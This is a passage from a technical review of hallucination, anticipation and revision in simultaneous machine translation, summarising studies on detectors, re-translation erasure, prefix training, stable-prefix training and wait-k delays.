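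Another approach compares meanings across languages. A model such as LaBSE turns the source and the translation into lists of numbers, which should be similar if the two sentences mean the same thing. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) report that this similarity detects hallucinations better than measures, taken from the translation model's internals, of how much the source contributed to each word.

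All of these methods assess each sentence as a whole. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) proposed assessing each word instead, using a detector trained on translations with automatically inserted errors. Guerreiro and colleagues tested this detector on natural output and found that the great majority of the translations it flagged were correct. They suspected that it had learned to spot artificial replacements, which look different from real hallucinations and sometimes resemble synonyms.

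Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, applied the idea to Sinhala-to-English translation. They corrupted correct English translations by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites, exchanging subject and object, or having a model rewrite the sentence loosely. Their detector takes both the Sinhala and the English as input and marks each English word as faithful or hallucinated. It reached an F1 score of 0.841 on held-out examples (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

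All the corruptions were edits to English text, so the detector might have learned to recognise odd English without using the Sinhala source. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke checked for this by removing the source. The detector's score for ranking corrupted sentences above faithful ones fell from 0.970 to 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. It flagged only 4.5% of faithful translations when they were paired with their own source, but all of them when they were paired with a different one. A second detector, trained on English alone, still scored 0.850, so the edits did leave traces in the English, but the main detector evidently used the source as well.

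On this artificial test the detector beat both sequence probability (0.880) and LaBSE (0.882), and the best combination of the three gave sequence probability no weight. This result seems to contradict Guerreiro and colleagues because the two studies tested different things. Sequence probability is often low when a sentence has lost its source altogether, but a changed digit in an otherwise good sentence hardly affects it.

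The detector's performance on real translations is unknown. It flagged between 51 and 433 of the 1,485 translations from each of eight systems, but nobody has labelled these by hand. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke found two likely sources of false alarms: synonyms, such as "said" for "stated", and subjects and auxiliary verbs that English grammar needs but colloquial Sinhala leaves out. These subjects and auxiliary verbs also inflate the alignment rates.

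### What still works on a source prefix

Researchers developed these sentence-level methods for complete sources and for faults that spoil most of a translation. A fabricated continuation usually follows a correct beginning, which causes some of the methods to miss it.

The perturbation test would not flag *el mundo* as a hallucination. *Yo animo a todo el mundo* shares three of its six words and two of its five word pairs with *yo animo a todos ustedes*. Its adjusted BLEU is therefore between 0.4 and 0.5 however we weight the two, which is at least forty times the threshold for a hallucination. We can't fix this by treating the next source word as the perturbation and raising the threshold, because a new source word often should change the translation. The next section describes experiments that count such revisions.

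Checking for repetition doesn't require the missing part of the source, so it can still be used, but prefixes produce short outputs that may not repeat a long enough sequence to be caught. The test that Guerreiro and colleagues tried would miss *Ahora debería, debería, debería*, because no four-word sequence appears in it twice. It also can't detect additions that don't repeat.

Sequence probability is useful in live settings because it is available while the model is still writing, but averaging it over tokens can hide a guess. In the invented example from the previous section, *yo animo a todos ustedes* had a 45% chance of being right. Spread over six tokens, including the end-of-sentence token, that is equivalent to a probability of 0.88 per token, which makes the model look confident. Single-word probabilities help show where a guess begins, since *ustedes* had a probability of only 0.53.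 They do not show how far the guess extends, because words that follow from it, like *miembros* after *nuestros*, can have a high probability.

Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence that the probability a model gives to a single word can help identify unsupported text. In a German–English wait-1 model, the words counted by the prefix-based rate had an average probability of 0.40, compared with 0.61 for the other words. The counted words include correct anticipations, so the lower probability is a sign of missing support rather than of error.

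Disagreement among repeated translations should work similarly. If the model's probabilities reflect the possible endings, its attempts will agree on *yo animo a* and then diverge where the source no longer supports the translation. But a full-sentence model may add *todo el mundo* every time, in which case its attempts won't disagree even though the source doesn't support those words.

Similarity scores can compare a prefix with its translation as easily as they compare two complete sentences. But they would not distinguish between a short invented addition, a correct guess at the withheld text, and an awkward but faithful fragment, because all three can lower the score.

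Word-level detectors look like the best fit. We could run one twice, first on the translation with the source prefix and then on the same translation with the full source. A word flagged only the first time would be a correct anticipation, and one flagged both times would be a possible fabrication. This would not separate fabrications from mistranslations, because a detector like Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's flags a wrong number just as it flags an invented one. They trained theirs on complete sentences, so its accuracy on prefixes is unknown.

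### Locating errors with quiz questions

None of these methods distinguishes a stray "a" from an invention that misleads the reader. In *SimQA*, Han, Carpuat and Boyd-Graber (2022) approached this problem by testing translations on a task that uses them. They took questions from Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the clues go from hard to easy and contestants may interrupt as soon as they know the answer. A wait-k model translated Polish questions into English word by word. After each English word, a question-answering system updated its list of guesses and decided whether to answer.

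Han and colleagues tracked the correct answer's position in the list to locate errors. They used the reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct answer comes first, 1/4 when it comes fourth, and 0 when it is not among the top 50. A sudden drop suggests that the latest English word has led the system away from the correct answer. They also recorded which English words had no link to the source, to compare the two signals.

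One question has the answer "longitude" and begins by describing an angle between two half-planes that meet at the earth's axis. A wait-9 model translated the Polish word for "dihedral" as "double-wall", and the correct answer fell slightly in rank. The model then wrote "southern" twice where the human translation has "half-plane", and the rank dropped steeply each time. A later "a" also had no link to the source but caused no drop. The rank therefore distinguished a serious error from a harmless function word, which HR cannot do.

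"Southern" looks like a mistranslation of "meridian", although Han and colleagues call it a hallucination with no similar word in the source. The model had already been given the Polish word for "meridian", *południk*, which comes from *południe*, meaning both "south" and "noon". Further on, the same model translated the Polish for "from the prime meridian" as "from the south of the zero". The alignment software seems to have missed the link between "southern" and *południk* because the pairing is so unusual. A missing link and a steep drop together show that something has gone wrong, but only someone who knows Polish can tell which cell of the table the word belongs in.

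Omissions affect the rank of the correct answer differently. In a question about Mount Kenya, a wait-3 model translated the first clause and then wrote nothing more while the remaining clues arrived. The correct answer's rank stayed flat for over half the question, and the system's final guess was wrong.

The quiz is also a fairer measure of anticipation than the prefix-based rate. A correct guess about what the speaker will say next should help the system answer sooner, and only a wrong guess should hurt it. Han and colleagues combined speed and accuracy into the expected chance of beating an average human player. This chance was highest for wait-9 and fell with longer delays, although BLEU scores did not fall. So a reader who needs an answer quickly may be better off with a slightly worse translation that arrives sooner.

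The method's main weakness is that it misses invented details that don't affect the answer. It may also miss errors that would confuse a person if a good question-answering system can recover from them. Han and colleagues found the same overall pattern across delays with three different systems, but they have not tested the method with human contestants.

### What human annotators can settle

Automatic methods have to be checked against human judgement, which is expensive to collect because hallucinations are rare when the source sentence is complete. Earlier work had reported rates of 0.2% to 2%, and Guerreiro and colleagues expected a rate near the bottom of that range. At 0.2%, a random sample of 3,415 translations would contain about seven hallucinations. The researchers therefore had professional translators label 3,415 translations that various detectors had flagged as suspicious. The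 translators found 294 hallucinations and 1,073 lesser errors, and judged the other 2,048 translations correct.

Selecting the sample this way made the study possible but limits its conclusions. The 9% share of hallucinations is not an estimate of how often the model hallucinates in general. Any hallucination that all the detectors missed is absent from the data, so the comparison shows which detector found more of the known cases, but not what share of all hallucinations each one found. The study covers one language pair and a small translation model of a type that was standard at the time. Guerreiro and colleagues also point out that the labels record what translators saw in the text, which does not establish whether the model was disregarding the source when it produced that text.

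Source prefixes make the annotators' task harder. Annotators have to judge each target word against the prefix and then against the full sentence, preferably in that order, because once they know that the speaker went on to say "you", they will find it hard to judge whether "I encourage all of" supported *todos*. Support is also a matter of degree. In the invented example, *todos* has a 15% chance of turning out wrong, which a yes-or-no label would not show.

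Annotators may also disagree about what a partial translation should contain. In the interpreting research that Han and colleagues review, experts accept that interpreters sometimes drop unimportant information. Interpreters generally put faithfulness first, but they weigh it against fluency and timing differently depending on the setting, such as a technical congress or a press conference. An annotator thinking of the congress might reject a guess that one thinking of the press conference would accept.

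## One model given longer and longer prefixes

Re-translation removes the need for some of this annotation. When a system translates a sentence again each time more of the source arrives, its later translations show which earlier words it dropped. Researchers can count those words without an aligner or a human reference, then read individual sentences to see what the words were.

### Counting the words a system takes back

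Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2019), in *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation*, write oᵢ for the i-th version of the translation and define the number of words erased at that step as

E(i) = |oᵢ₋₁| − |LCP(oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁)|

The bars mean length in words, and LCP is the longest common prefix, the opening words that the two versions share. *Yo animo a todo el mundo* has six words and shares the first three with *yo animo a todos ustedes*, so the system erases three. The erasure figure used earlier is the total number of words erased across all steps divided by the length of the final translation, here 3/5 or 0.6.

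This count means little on its own. A system erases nothing if it keeps a wrong word, or if it shows nothing until the speaker has finished. Correct guesses are never erased, so the count misses them. A low count is good only if the final translation is no worse and the delay is no longer.

### What full-sentence models add

Niehues and colleagues, whose model produced *todo el mundo*, call such completions "fantasized". They also print a series of German prefixes with English translations from two models, one trained on full sentences and the other on both full sentences and prefixes. Given only *Und*, the full-sentence model produced the "and so on" mentioned earlier, while the other wrote "And". Both models translated *Und ich habe* ("and I have") correctly. For *Und ich empfehle Ihnen* ("and I recommend to you"), the full-sentence model wrote "And I recommend you to you", and the other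 wrote "And I recommend you".

Niehues and colleagues report that most errors occurred on prefixes of one or two words, but this last example shows that longer prefixes can also cause errors. The full-sentence model translated those four German words correctly only when a full stop followed them. A full stop carries information, since it rules out a continuation, but "you to you" is not a sensible guess at any continuation. The model seems to have made this error because the input looked unfamiliar, not because a word was missing.

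Punctuation can also cause the opposite fault, where the translation stops while the source is still growing. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a live system that sometimes wrote a full stop or similar mark too early, after which the end-of-sentence token dominated the following predictions. Letting the system rewrite its last two tokens fixed the problem.

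Full-sentence models do not always complete the sentence. In *A General Framework for Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Simultaneous Translation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) found that their model tended to stop after translating the words it was given. They attached an end marker to every source prefix, as in training, which may have made the prefixes look more like finished sentences. The translation could still be wrong when the model stopped. Given a Chinese name and the word for "you", the model wrote "xiaoying you" and stopped, but the next character turned "you" into "hello". This is a mistranslation rather than a fabrication, because the model translated a word it could see, but it also came from translating too soon.

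### Training on unfinished sentences

If full-sentence models invent endings because they have never seen an unfinished sentence, training them on unfinished sentences should help. Niehues and colleagues tested this by further training an English–Spanish model on talks in several different ways. They measured the length of its output on every prefix of one set of talks, and counted corrected words on speech-recognition output from another set.

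| Further training | BLEU on full sentences | Tokens written for all prefixes | Words corrected | Updates with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.33 | 509,000 | 182,000 | 15,000 |
| Prefixes only | 30.29 | 375,000 | 98,000 | 11,800 |
| Prefixes and full sentences | 31.27 | 376,000 | 101,000 | 12,000 |
| Rewards, full sentences only | 31.25 | 540,000 | 179,000 | 15,100 |
| Rewards, prefixes and full sentences | 31.21 | 377,000 | 82,000 | 11,500 |

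Training on prefixes alone nearly halved the number of corrections but lowered BLEU on complete sentences by about one point. Mixing in an equal number of full sentences, which Niehues and colleagues call multi-task training, recovered that point and kept almost all of the reduction in corrections.

The drop in tokens is in some ways better evidence than the drop in corrections. A model could make fewer corrections by keeping its guesses, but this one also wrote a quarter less text. Some of the missing text will have been repetition, like *debería, debería, debería*, and the totals don't separate this from invented endings. Reward training without prefixes made the output longer, even though the scoring formula penalised excess length. The formula was applied to complete sentences, so the model got no practice in stopping early.

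German–English improved less than Spanish. Multi-task training reduced the number of corrected words by 30%, from 246,000 to 172,000, compared with about 45% for Spanish. The number of updates that changed something fell only from 23,600 to 23,100, so a viewer would have seen changes almost as often as before, although each one affected about seven words instead of ten. Niehues and colleagues suspect that the difference in word order is the cause. This fits the theory, since training on prefixes can teach a model to stop but can't supply a German verb that the speaker hasn't said yet.

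The training pairs themselves contain some guesswork, particularly when source and translation are cut to the same proportion. In an example from Arivazhagan and colleagues, the German prefix *Die Führungskräfte der Republikaner rechtfertigen* is paired with "Republican leaders justified their". The German for "their" is the next word, so this pair teaches the model to write a word before its source arrives. The method still did as well as cutting by word alignment, both in their preliminary tests and in those of Niehues and colleagues. Perhaps being one word ahead matters little compared with trying to finish every sentence.

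Results on complete sentences differ between studies. Yao and Haddow (2020), in *Dynamic Masking for Improved Stability in Online Spoken Language Translation*, also trained on prefixes and got better translations of prefixes but generally worse translations of full sentences. They had to mix the data carefully to get any benefit. When Arivazhagan and colleagues limited a system to erasing at most one word for every five it finally showed, their model gave much worse translations without prefix training than with it, at the same delay.

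### Rewarding early text

The theory section left open whether rewards for guessing can cause a translation model to write unsupported text. An experiment from September 2026 comes close to testing this. In *Persistent Delivery Optimization for Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with Revisions*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a system that takes in English speech and replaces its whole translation every two seconds. They trained the same starting model with several different rewards.

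One reward gave credit at every update for the share of the reference translation that the current draft already contained. It took nothing off for wrong words in the draft. Another used the same measure but counted only the opening part of the draft that survived every later revision:

pₜ = LCP(dₜ, dₜ₊₁, …, d_T)

where dₜ is the draft at update t and d_T is the final one. Both rewards also included the quality of the final translation.

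Before this training, the system erased 1.11 words for each final word, averaged over five target languages (counting characters instead of words for Chinese and Japanese). Rewarding the visible draft raised the figure to 4.51, and rewarding only the surviving part lowered it to 0.94. Final quality hardly differed between the two, at 31.3 and 31.6 BLEU, so someone who checked only the finished translations would not have noticed that one system showed users several times as much text that it later erased.

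Wan and colleagues did not classify the erased words, so we can't tell how many were fabrications. Their result shows that rewarding early matches without penalising mistakes can make a system write far more text that it later erases. Kalai and colleagues predict this kind of behaviour when tests never penalise wrong answers.

### Holding back the last words

A system can also leave the model unchanged and choose which of its words to show. Invented text tends to come at the end of the output, after the words that the prefix supports, so Google Translate hides the last few words of an unfinished translation. It also uses a second rule that favours words already on screen. Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues also tested the two rules separately on English talks translated into German.

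| Method | BLEU | Lag in seconds | Words erased per final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain re-translation | 20.40 | 4.13 | 2.11 |
| Favour earlier words | 20.03 | 3.00 | 0.72 |
| Hide the last 10 words | 20.40 | 5.98 | 0.53 |
| Favour earlier words and hide the last 5 | 20.17 | 4.11 | 0.12 |

Hiding ten words removed three quarters of the erasure and did not change the final translation, but viewers had to wait almost two seconds longer for stable text. Many sentences are not much longer than ten words, so hiding ten practically means waiting until the sentence ends.

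The second rule changes the probabilities. If the previous version had the word y′ at some position, the new probability of a word y there is

p′(y) = (1 − β) × p(y) + β × δ(y, y′)

where δ is 1 if y and y′ are the same word and 0 otherwise. The rule applies only as long as the new version has followed the old one exactly. Recall the system that wrote "New drugs may be lung and ovarian cancer" before the German verb arrived. Suppose that, with the verb, the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.90 and "be" only 0.05 (these numbers are invented). With β = 0.5, "be" rises to 0.525 and "slow" falls to 0.45. A decoder that takes the likeliest word at each position would keep the mistake. The actual system used beam search, which compares several longer candidates and can still choose "slow", but the small loss in BLEU suggests that some bad early words did survive. So this rule can lower erasure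 by making a fabrication permanent, which is the reverse of what a viewer needs. Both rules remain in use. *ReSCUE* (2026), a system that translates sign language from video, combines them to limit flicker.

Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues also report results for re-translation without either rule into six other languages. The system erased 5.25 words per final word in French and 4.34 in Spanish, but only 2.31 in Portuguese, 2.11 in German and 2.08 in Italian. Word order can't explain this pattern, since French and Spanish word order is closer to English than German word order is. The pattern fits the prediction that full-sentence models rewrite their endings even between similar languages, but that prediction doesn't explain why Spanish is so much worse than Portuguese. Part of the erasure may also be harmless rewording.

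### Testing each word against what comes next

Always hiding the same number of words is wasteful, because some prefixes support every word of their translation and others support almost none. The alternative is to check whether a word stays in the translation when the model is given more of the source.

Cho and Esipova (2016), in *Can neural machine translation do simultaneous translation?*, used the real continuation of the source sentence to decide when to write each word, in a system that could not revise its output. Before writing a word, the system read one to three more source words and predicted the target word again. Under one rule it waited if the most likely word had changed, and under a more cautious rule it waited if its first prediction had become less probable.

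The first rule allowed some errors. In an English–Russian example, the model wrote the adjectives for "normal" and "infrared" in the plural before it had read the noun, "photography". Russian adjectives must agree with their noun, so once the model had read "photography", it changed the meaning to "photos" to match the plural adjectives. The same rule produced repeated phrases, which Cho and Esipova attribute to its failure to account for drops in confidence.

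Reading ahead takes time. Yao and Haddow instead guessed how the source would continue. Their system translates the prefix, adds one or more guessed words, translates the result, and shows only the opening words that the two translations share. Here it is at work on "Here are two patients", with a small language model supplying the guesses:

| English received | Translation | With the guessed continuation | Shown |
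|---|---|---|---|
| Here | Hier sehen sie es ("here you see it") | Here's → Hier ist es | Hier |
| Here are | Hier sind sie ("here they are") | Here are some → Hier sind einige davon | Hier sind |
| Here are two | Hier sind zwei davon ("here are two of them") | Here are two things → Hier sind zwei Dinge | Hier sind zwei |
| Here are two patients | Hier sind zwei Patienten | Here are two patients. → Hier sind zwei Patienten. | Hier sind zwei Patienten |

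The full-sentence model turned each of the first three prefixes into a complete German sentence, and each time the comparison removed the invented part. None of the guesses was right, since the speaker went on to say neither "some" nor "things". But a wrong continuation was enough to show that *sie* and *davon* did not depend on anything in the source.

Extending the prefix with random words from the vocabulary also reduced erasure. Comparing the translation with those produced by three random continuations of five tokens each brought erasure down to 0.22, with an average lag of 11.2 tokens. Using a single likely next word instead gave an erasure of 3.83 and a lag of 1.54 tokens. Yao and Haddow suggest that random continuations expose more of the instability because a plausible one tends to produce the same translation again.

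In another of their examples, the speaker had said "to paraphrase: it's not the strongest of", and the model ended its translation with *nicht die Stärke der Dinge*, "not the strength of things", although nobody had mentioned things. The language model predicted "the" as the next word, and the translation of the longer text ended in the same phrase, so the system showed it. At the next step the prediction was "world", and the two translations differed, starting with their first words. When that happens, the system keeps what is already on the screen, so "of things" stayed there. This example confirms the possibility raised in the previous section that a model might add the same stock phrase every time, which a test based on disagreement would not detect.

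### Stable prefixes

A training method can make this comparison in advance, when the complete sentence is available. The opening part of a prefix's translation that agrees with the translation of the full sentence is its *stable prefix*. Hoang, Axelrod and Post (2026), in *Dynamic Lagging using Stable-Prefix Training for Simultaneous Translation*, use stable prefixes to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. They illustrate the idea with an English question translated into German:

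| English received | Translation | Stable prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Does | Macht ("does" or "makes") | (nothing) |
| Does he | Tut er das ("does he do that") | (nothing) |
| Does he playfully | Tut er das spielerisch ("does he do that playfully") | (nothing) |
| Does he playfully tease | Neckt er ("does he tease") | Neckt er |
| Does he playfully tease you? | Neckt er dich spielerisch? | Neckt er dich spielerisch? |

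A German yes-or-no question has no counterpart to the English "does" and begins with the main verb, which is the fourth word of this English sentence. After two words, the model fills the gap with *tut* ("does") and adds *das* ("that") as its object, although nothing in the English corresponds to *das* and the speaker is not asking whether "he" does "that". The model keeps this reading for another step and drops it when "tease" arrives. It then writes only two words, although it could also translate "playfully". Waiting is sensible because *dich* ("you") has to come before *spielerisch* ("playfully"), and the speaker hasn't said "you" yet.

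To build their training data, Hoang and colleagues have the model translate the complete sentence, giving f, and then translate each prefix i, giving pᵢ. They measure how many opening words the two share (characters, for Japanese and Chinese):

ℓᵢ = |LCP(pᵢ, f)|

The training target for prefix i is the first mᵢ words of f, where mᵢ is the largest ℓ found so far. Taking the maximum means that the target never shrinks, even if a later prefix happens to get a worse translation. (The formula in the body of the paper takes the maximum over earlier prefixes only, but the pseudocode and the example above include the current one.)

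An earlier method, *LEAPT* (2023), keeps a prefix for training only if its whole translation agrees with the start of a full-sentence translation. It would discard the first three rows of the table. Hoang and colleagues keep those rows with an empty target, so their model also trains on examples where the correct output is nothing.

A guessed word still counts as stable if the rest of the sentence happens to confirm it. Suppose the model always translates "I encourage all of" as *yo animo a todos ustedes*. With the invented probabilities, 45% of speakers continue with "you", and the target then includes *ustedes*. If the speaker says "them" or "our members" (40%), the target ends after *todos*, and if the speaker says "Spain" (15%), it ends after *a*. After *todos*, a model that learned these proportions exactly would give *ustedes* a probability of 0.53 and stopping a probability of 0.47,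 so it would still write *ustedes* if it had to take the likelier option.

Hoang and colleagues therefore add a threshold. The system writes the next word only if

P(best word) − P(end of sentence) ≥ τ

In the example, the difference is 0.70 before *todos* and 0.06 before *ustedes*. With τ = 0.5, the system would write *yo animo a todos* and wait. The ideal predictor described earlier, which uses only complete translations, could not do this.

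### Cutting a sentence in two

Hoang and colleagues cut each test sentence in two at every possible word boundary to find out how much damage an early translation does. The model translates the first part, then must keep that translation unchanged while it adds the rest. They score the combined result with COMET, here on a scale of 0 to 100. In the prompt, they tell the model that the sentence is incomplete and ask it to translate only what the source supports so far.

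| Target language and model | COMET, full sentence | COMET, worst cut | Average lag in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, original | 85.9 | 80.9 | 0.82 |
| German, trained on stable prefixes | 87.1 | 85.1 | 2.21 |
| Japanese, original | 89.2 | 81.3 | 0.11 |
| Japanese, trained on stable prefixes | 90.4 | 90.0 | 3.06 |
| Chinese, original | 88.1 | 85.8 | 0.60 |
| Chinese, trained on stable prefixes | 88.8 | 88.4 | 3.11 |

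The original model lost up to eight points even when told that the sentence was unfinished, mostly when the cut came early in the sentence. After training on stable prefixes, it lost at most 0.4 points in Japanese and Chinese and 2.0 in German.

The gain came with a longer wait, as the Japanese lag rose by about three words, or a little over a second of ordinary speech. The original model lagged by 0.11 words, so it kept pace with the English almost word for word, although Japanese puts its verbs last. Some of the improvement must come from waiting longer. To check this, Hoang and colleagues varied the threshold and compared the models over the same range of delays. The trained model still did better than the original in all nine combinations of three languages and three test sets.

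Hoang and colleagues also tried to improve on it with a *continuation model*, which received further training on sentences whose translation was already partly written, something the first model had never practised. The score at the worst Japanese cut fell to 75.7, below the original model's, and the scores at the worst German and Chinese cuts were about where they had started. They suggest that the new training examples diluted the more useful ones. The continuation model was still the best of the three for German when averaged over the range of delays, because it could work at shorter delays than the others.

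Training on prefixes does not explain the higher scores on full sentences. Hoang and colleagues trained a control model on the same kind of data without any prefixes, and it scored 86.8 for German, 90.5 for Japanese and 88.8 for Chinese, practically the same as the model trained on stable prefixes. Over the whole range of delays, the control was nearly as good for Japanese (87.1 against 87.2), and it fell behind mainly when the system had to write early.

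The two models differ more clearly in calibration. Hoang and colleagues compared the models' confidence that they should write another word with how often the stable prefix did continue. The average gap between the two is the expected calibration error. Training on stable prefixes reduced this error by 31–46%, depending on the language, and by 48–55% when the model had seen at most 30% of the sentence. The control model's error stayed close to the original model's. These figures come from 64 sentences, and the original model's own translations define what counts as stable. They show that the trained model had learned to predict when the original model would revise its translation, which is useful for setting a threshold, but not that the stable words were correct.

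COMET does not measure how much of the damage was fabrication. A combined translation may score badly because the first half contains an invented object, the text repeats itself, an ambiguous word is mistranslated, or the two halves do not fit together grammatically. If the translation begins with *Tut er das spielerisch*, the second half has to fit "tease" into a question that already has a verb, and the German will be poor whether or not *das* counts as a hallucination. A small invented detail in an otherwise good sentence may hardly affect the score. Hoang and colleagues repeated their comparison across delays with MetricX, another automatic score, and reached the same conclusions, but MetricX also gives one number for the whole text. Nobody has yet labelled the individual words in these translations as supported or invented.

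### Replacing the missing words with a picture

If missing information causes the inventions, supplying it in another form should reduce them. Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, using models that translated English photo captions into French. They kept the first few words of each caption and replaced every later word with a placeholder. Some models received only this text, and others also received the photograph.

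Caglayan and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of visible words, always with the complete French caption as the target. Unlike the full-sentence models of Niehues and colleagues, these models were trained on sentences with hidden endings, but they learned to fill in the endings and never to stop where the visible words ran out. Much like the ideal predictor, the text-only models had to write a whole sentence from part of one.

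The models invented fluent, detailed continuations. From "an older woman in", the text-only model described a woman in a white T-shirt and sunglasses sitting on a bench. With the photograph, the model wrote that she was wearing a pink swimsuit and sitting on a rock by the water, which is close to the human caption. From "a jockey riding his", the text-only model put the jockey on a bicycle, an odd guess but an understandable one for a model trained on captions of everyday photographs. With the photograph, the model put him on a horse.

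The text-only model sometimes ignored words it was given. It translated "trees are in front", with the rest of the sentence hidden, as a sentence about bicycles in front of a building. Adding the picture did not prevent all such errors. For "girls wave purple flags", both kinds of model left out the flags and described the girls as wearing purple. The model with the photograph did place the girls in a city street, but it had them dancing, while the human caption has them parading.

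The next table gives METEOR scores, which compare a translation with a reference somewhat more loosely than BLEU does. For the last column, Caglayan and colleagues gave the wrong photographs to a model trained with the right ones.

| English words shown | Text only | Right photograph | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 25.9 |
| 6 | 39.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| 12 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
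| 20 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| All | 70.6 | 70.9 | 70.2 |

The photograph helped most when the model was given few words of the caption and made no significant difference when it was given all of them. A wrong photograph was worse than none, so the models were using the content of the photographs. Models trained on wrong photographs from the start learned to ignore them and did about as well as text-only models.

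The right photograph still helped less than more text did. With four words visible, the photograph added 3.7 points, while two more English words added 11.0. *LVP-M3* (2022), a later study of translation with pictures, found that pictures helped most when 20% to 40% of the source was hidden. When more was hidden, too little text remained for either version of the model to translate well.

METEOR has the same weakness as COMET here, since it scores the whole sentence and does not count inventions. In a related test, Caglayan and colleagues came closer to a direct count by hiding only the colour words. A colour is either right or wrong, and the context seldom reveals it. On the 247 test sentences with a hidden colour, text-only models got it right 32.5% of the time. The best models that were also given a photograph reached 44.5%, although the photograph usually showed the colour.

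## Models that must commit to words early

A re-translation system can remove a wrong guess when it next revises its translation, but a system that commits to its output has to keep the guess and continue the sentence from it. The wait-k schedule makes such guesses easy to study because it fixes how many source words the model has read at each step. Researchers can change k or the training data and compare the resulting translations.

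*CBSiMT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how committing to one word early can damage the rest of a translation. In an English talk, the speaker says "we're bringing them back in a contemporary story for children". A wait-k model translating into Chinese wrote "so we will take them back" and then "laboratory", apparently because the Chinese verb it had used often comes before a destination. When the rest of the English sentence arrived, the model could only add its translation after "laboratory". It continued with "contemporary story" and ended with "let the children know", which the speaker never said.

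### Matching the training to the delay

In the original wait-k experiments, Ma and colleagues trained Chinese–English models for several values of k and ran each model under every schedule. The table gives BLEU scores, which are high because each sentence had four reference translations.

| k at test time | Model trained for the same k | Full-sentence model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1 | 21.8 | 34.7 (trained for k = 3) |
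| 3 | 36.7 | 30.2 | 37.0 (trained for k = 7) |
| 5 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 39.4 (trained for k = 7) |
| 7 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 40.1 (trained for k = 9) |
| 9 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 41.0 (trained for k = 9) |

The full-sentence model scored 43.2 when it had the whole source. Under wait-1 its score fell by 21 points, while the model trained for wait-1 scored only 9 points below 43.2. At k = 9 the two models were about one point apart, so prefix training matters most when the model has read little of the source. However, the wait-1 model scored only 15.4 when it could read the whole sentence before writing, presumably because it had never learned to look far ahead in the source for the word it needed.

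At most delays, the best model was one trained to wait slightly longer than the test allowed. *Simul-LLM* (2023) reports the same pattern for large language models. Under the same test schedule, models tuned for wait-7 scored up to 2.6 BLEU higher than those tuned for wait-3. *Glancing Future for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (Guo, Zhang and Feng, 2023) reports a limit to this pattern in German–English translation. When tested at wait-1, a model trained for wait-3 beat one trained for wait-1, but a model trained for wait-5 did worse.

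Guo and colleagues argue that training with a very short delay makes hallucination worse because it forces the model to predict words without essential source information. Their training method starts with the whole source visible and gradually hides the later words. Models trained this way had a lower hallucination rate (HR) than ordinary wait-k models.

### How often the guesses come true

BLEU can't distinguish wrong guesses from other errors, so Ma and colleagues had bilingual speakers check 100 translations in each of four directions for anticipations like the early "met" in the sentence about Bush and Putin. The last column of the table estimates the share of all words that were wrong guesses. It is the product of the previous two columns, with accuracy converted to an error rate.

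| Direction | k | Sentences with an anticipation | Anticipated words | Anticipations that proved right | Wrong anticipations, share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 3 | 33% | 2.5% | 55% | 1.1% |
| Chinese to English | 7 | 9% | 0.6% | 67% | 0.2% |
| German to English | 3 | 44% | 4.5% | 26% | 3.3% |
| German to English | 7 | 8% | 0.6% | 60% | 0.2% |
| English to Chinese | 3 | 52% | 5.8% | 19% | 4.7% |
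| English to Chinese | 7 | 17% | 1.4% | 22% | 1.1% |
| English to German | 3 | 28% | 1.4% | 11% | 1.3% |
| English to German | 7 | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |

Waiting for four more words made anticipations rarer in every direction, and the remaining ones were more often right. The accuracy figures for k = 7 are based on very few words, since 0.6% of the words in 100 sentences is probably fewer than twenty.

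The direction of translation matters as much as the delay. A model translating English into German has usually read the verb before it needs to write it, but a model translating German into English often has to write the verb first, because the German verb comes at the end. One German clause says that people in Congress cannot agree on a course of action, and the verb for "agree" comes near the end. The model wrote "agreed" three words early, helped by the reflexive pronoun *sich*, which often accompanies that verb. It also had to guess the auxiliary, and wrote "has not agreed" where the German means "cannot agree".

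English to Chinese was the hardest direction because English often ends with a time phrase that Chinese needs much earlier. One English sentence describes the largest fire in the country's health system "since the founding of new China". A wait-3 model reached the time phrase's position in the Chinese sentence long before the speaker said the phrase, and it wrote the Chinese for "in recent years". Nothing in the English up to that point suggested either phrase. Ma and colleagues concede that no wait-k schedule works for this sentence and that a good system would wait until the sentence ends.

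Ma and colleagues also changed the ending of a sentence that a model had guessed correctly. The Chinese news sentence reads, word for word, "US authorities to Saudi reporter missing one case feel concern". A wait-3 model had read only as far as "case" when it finished writing "the us authorities are very concerned", which was correct. When the researchers replaced the last Chinese word with one meaning "dissatisfied", the model wrote the same translation, which was now wrong, and did not correct it after reading the new word. A wait-5 model wrote "have expressed dissatisfaction" because it had read the whole source sentence by then.

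The wait-3 model had the same input in both cases when it wrote "concerned". The word was a correct anticipation in one sentence and a fabrication in the other, and the only difference was a Chinese word it had not yet read. A high rate of correct guesses therefore gives some indication of how predictable the test sentences are, but does not show whether the model had evidence for a particular word.

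### Hallucination rates at different delays

Later studies used word alignment to count unsupported words over whole test sets. The rates they report for similar models differ by as much as a factor of ten. Zhong and colleagues found that 31.28% of the words in a German–English wait-1 model's output were hallucinations. *Better Simultaneous Translation with Monotonic Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports 3.1% for the same language pair and delay. *Investigating Hallucinations in Simultaneous Machine Translation* (Yu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure between the two.

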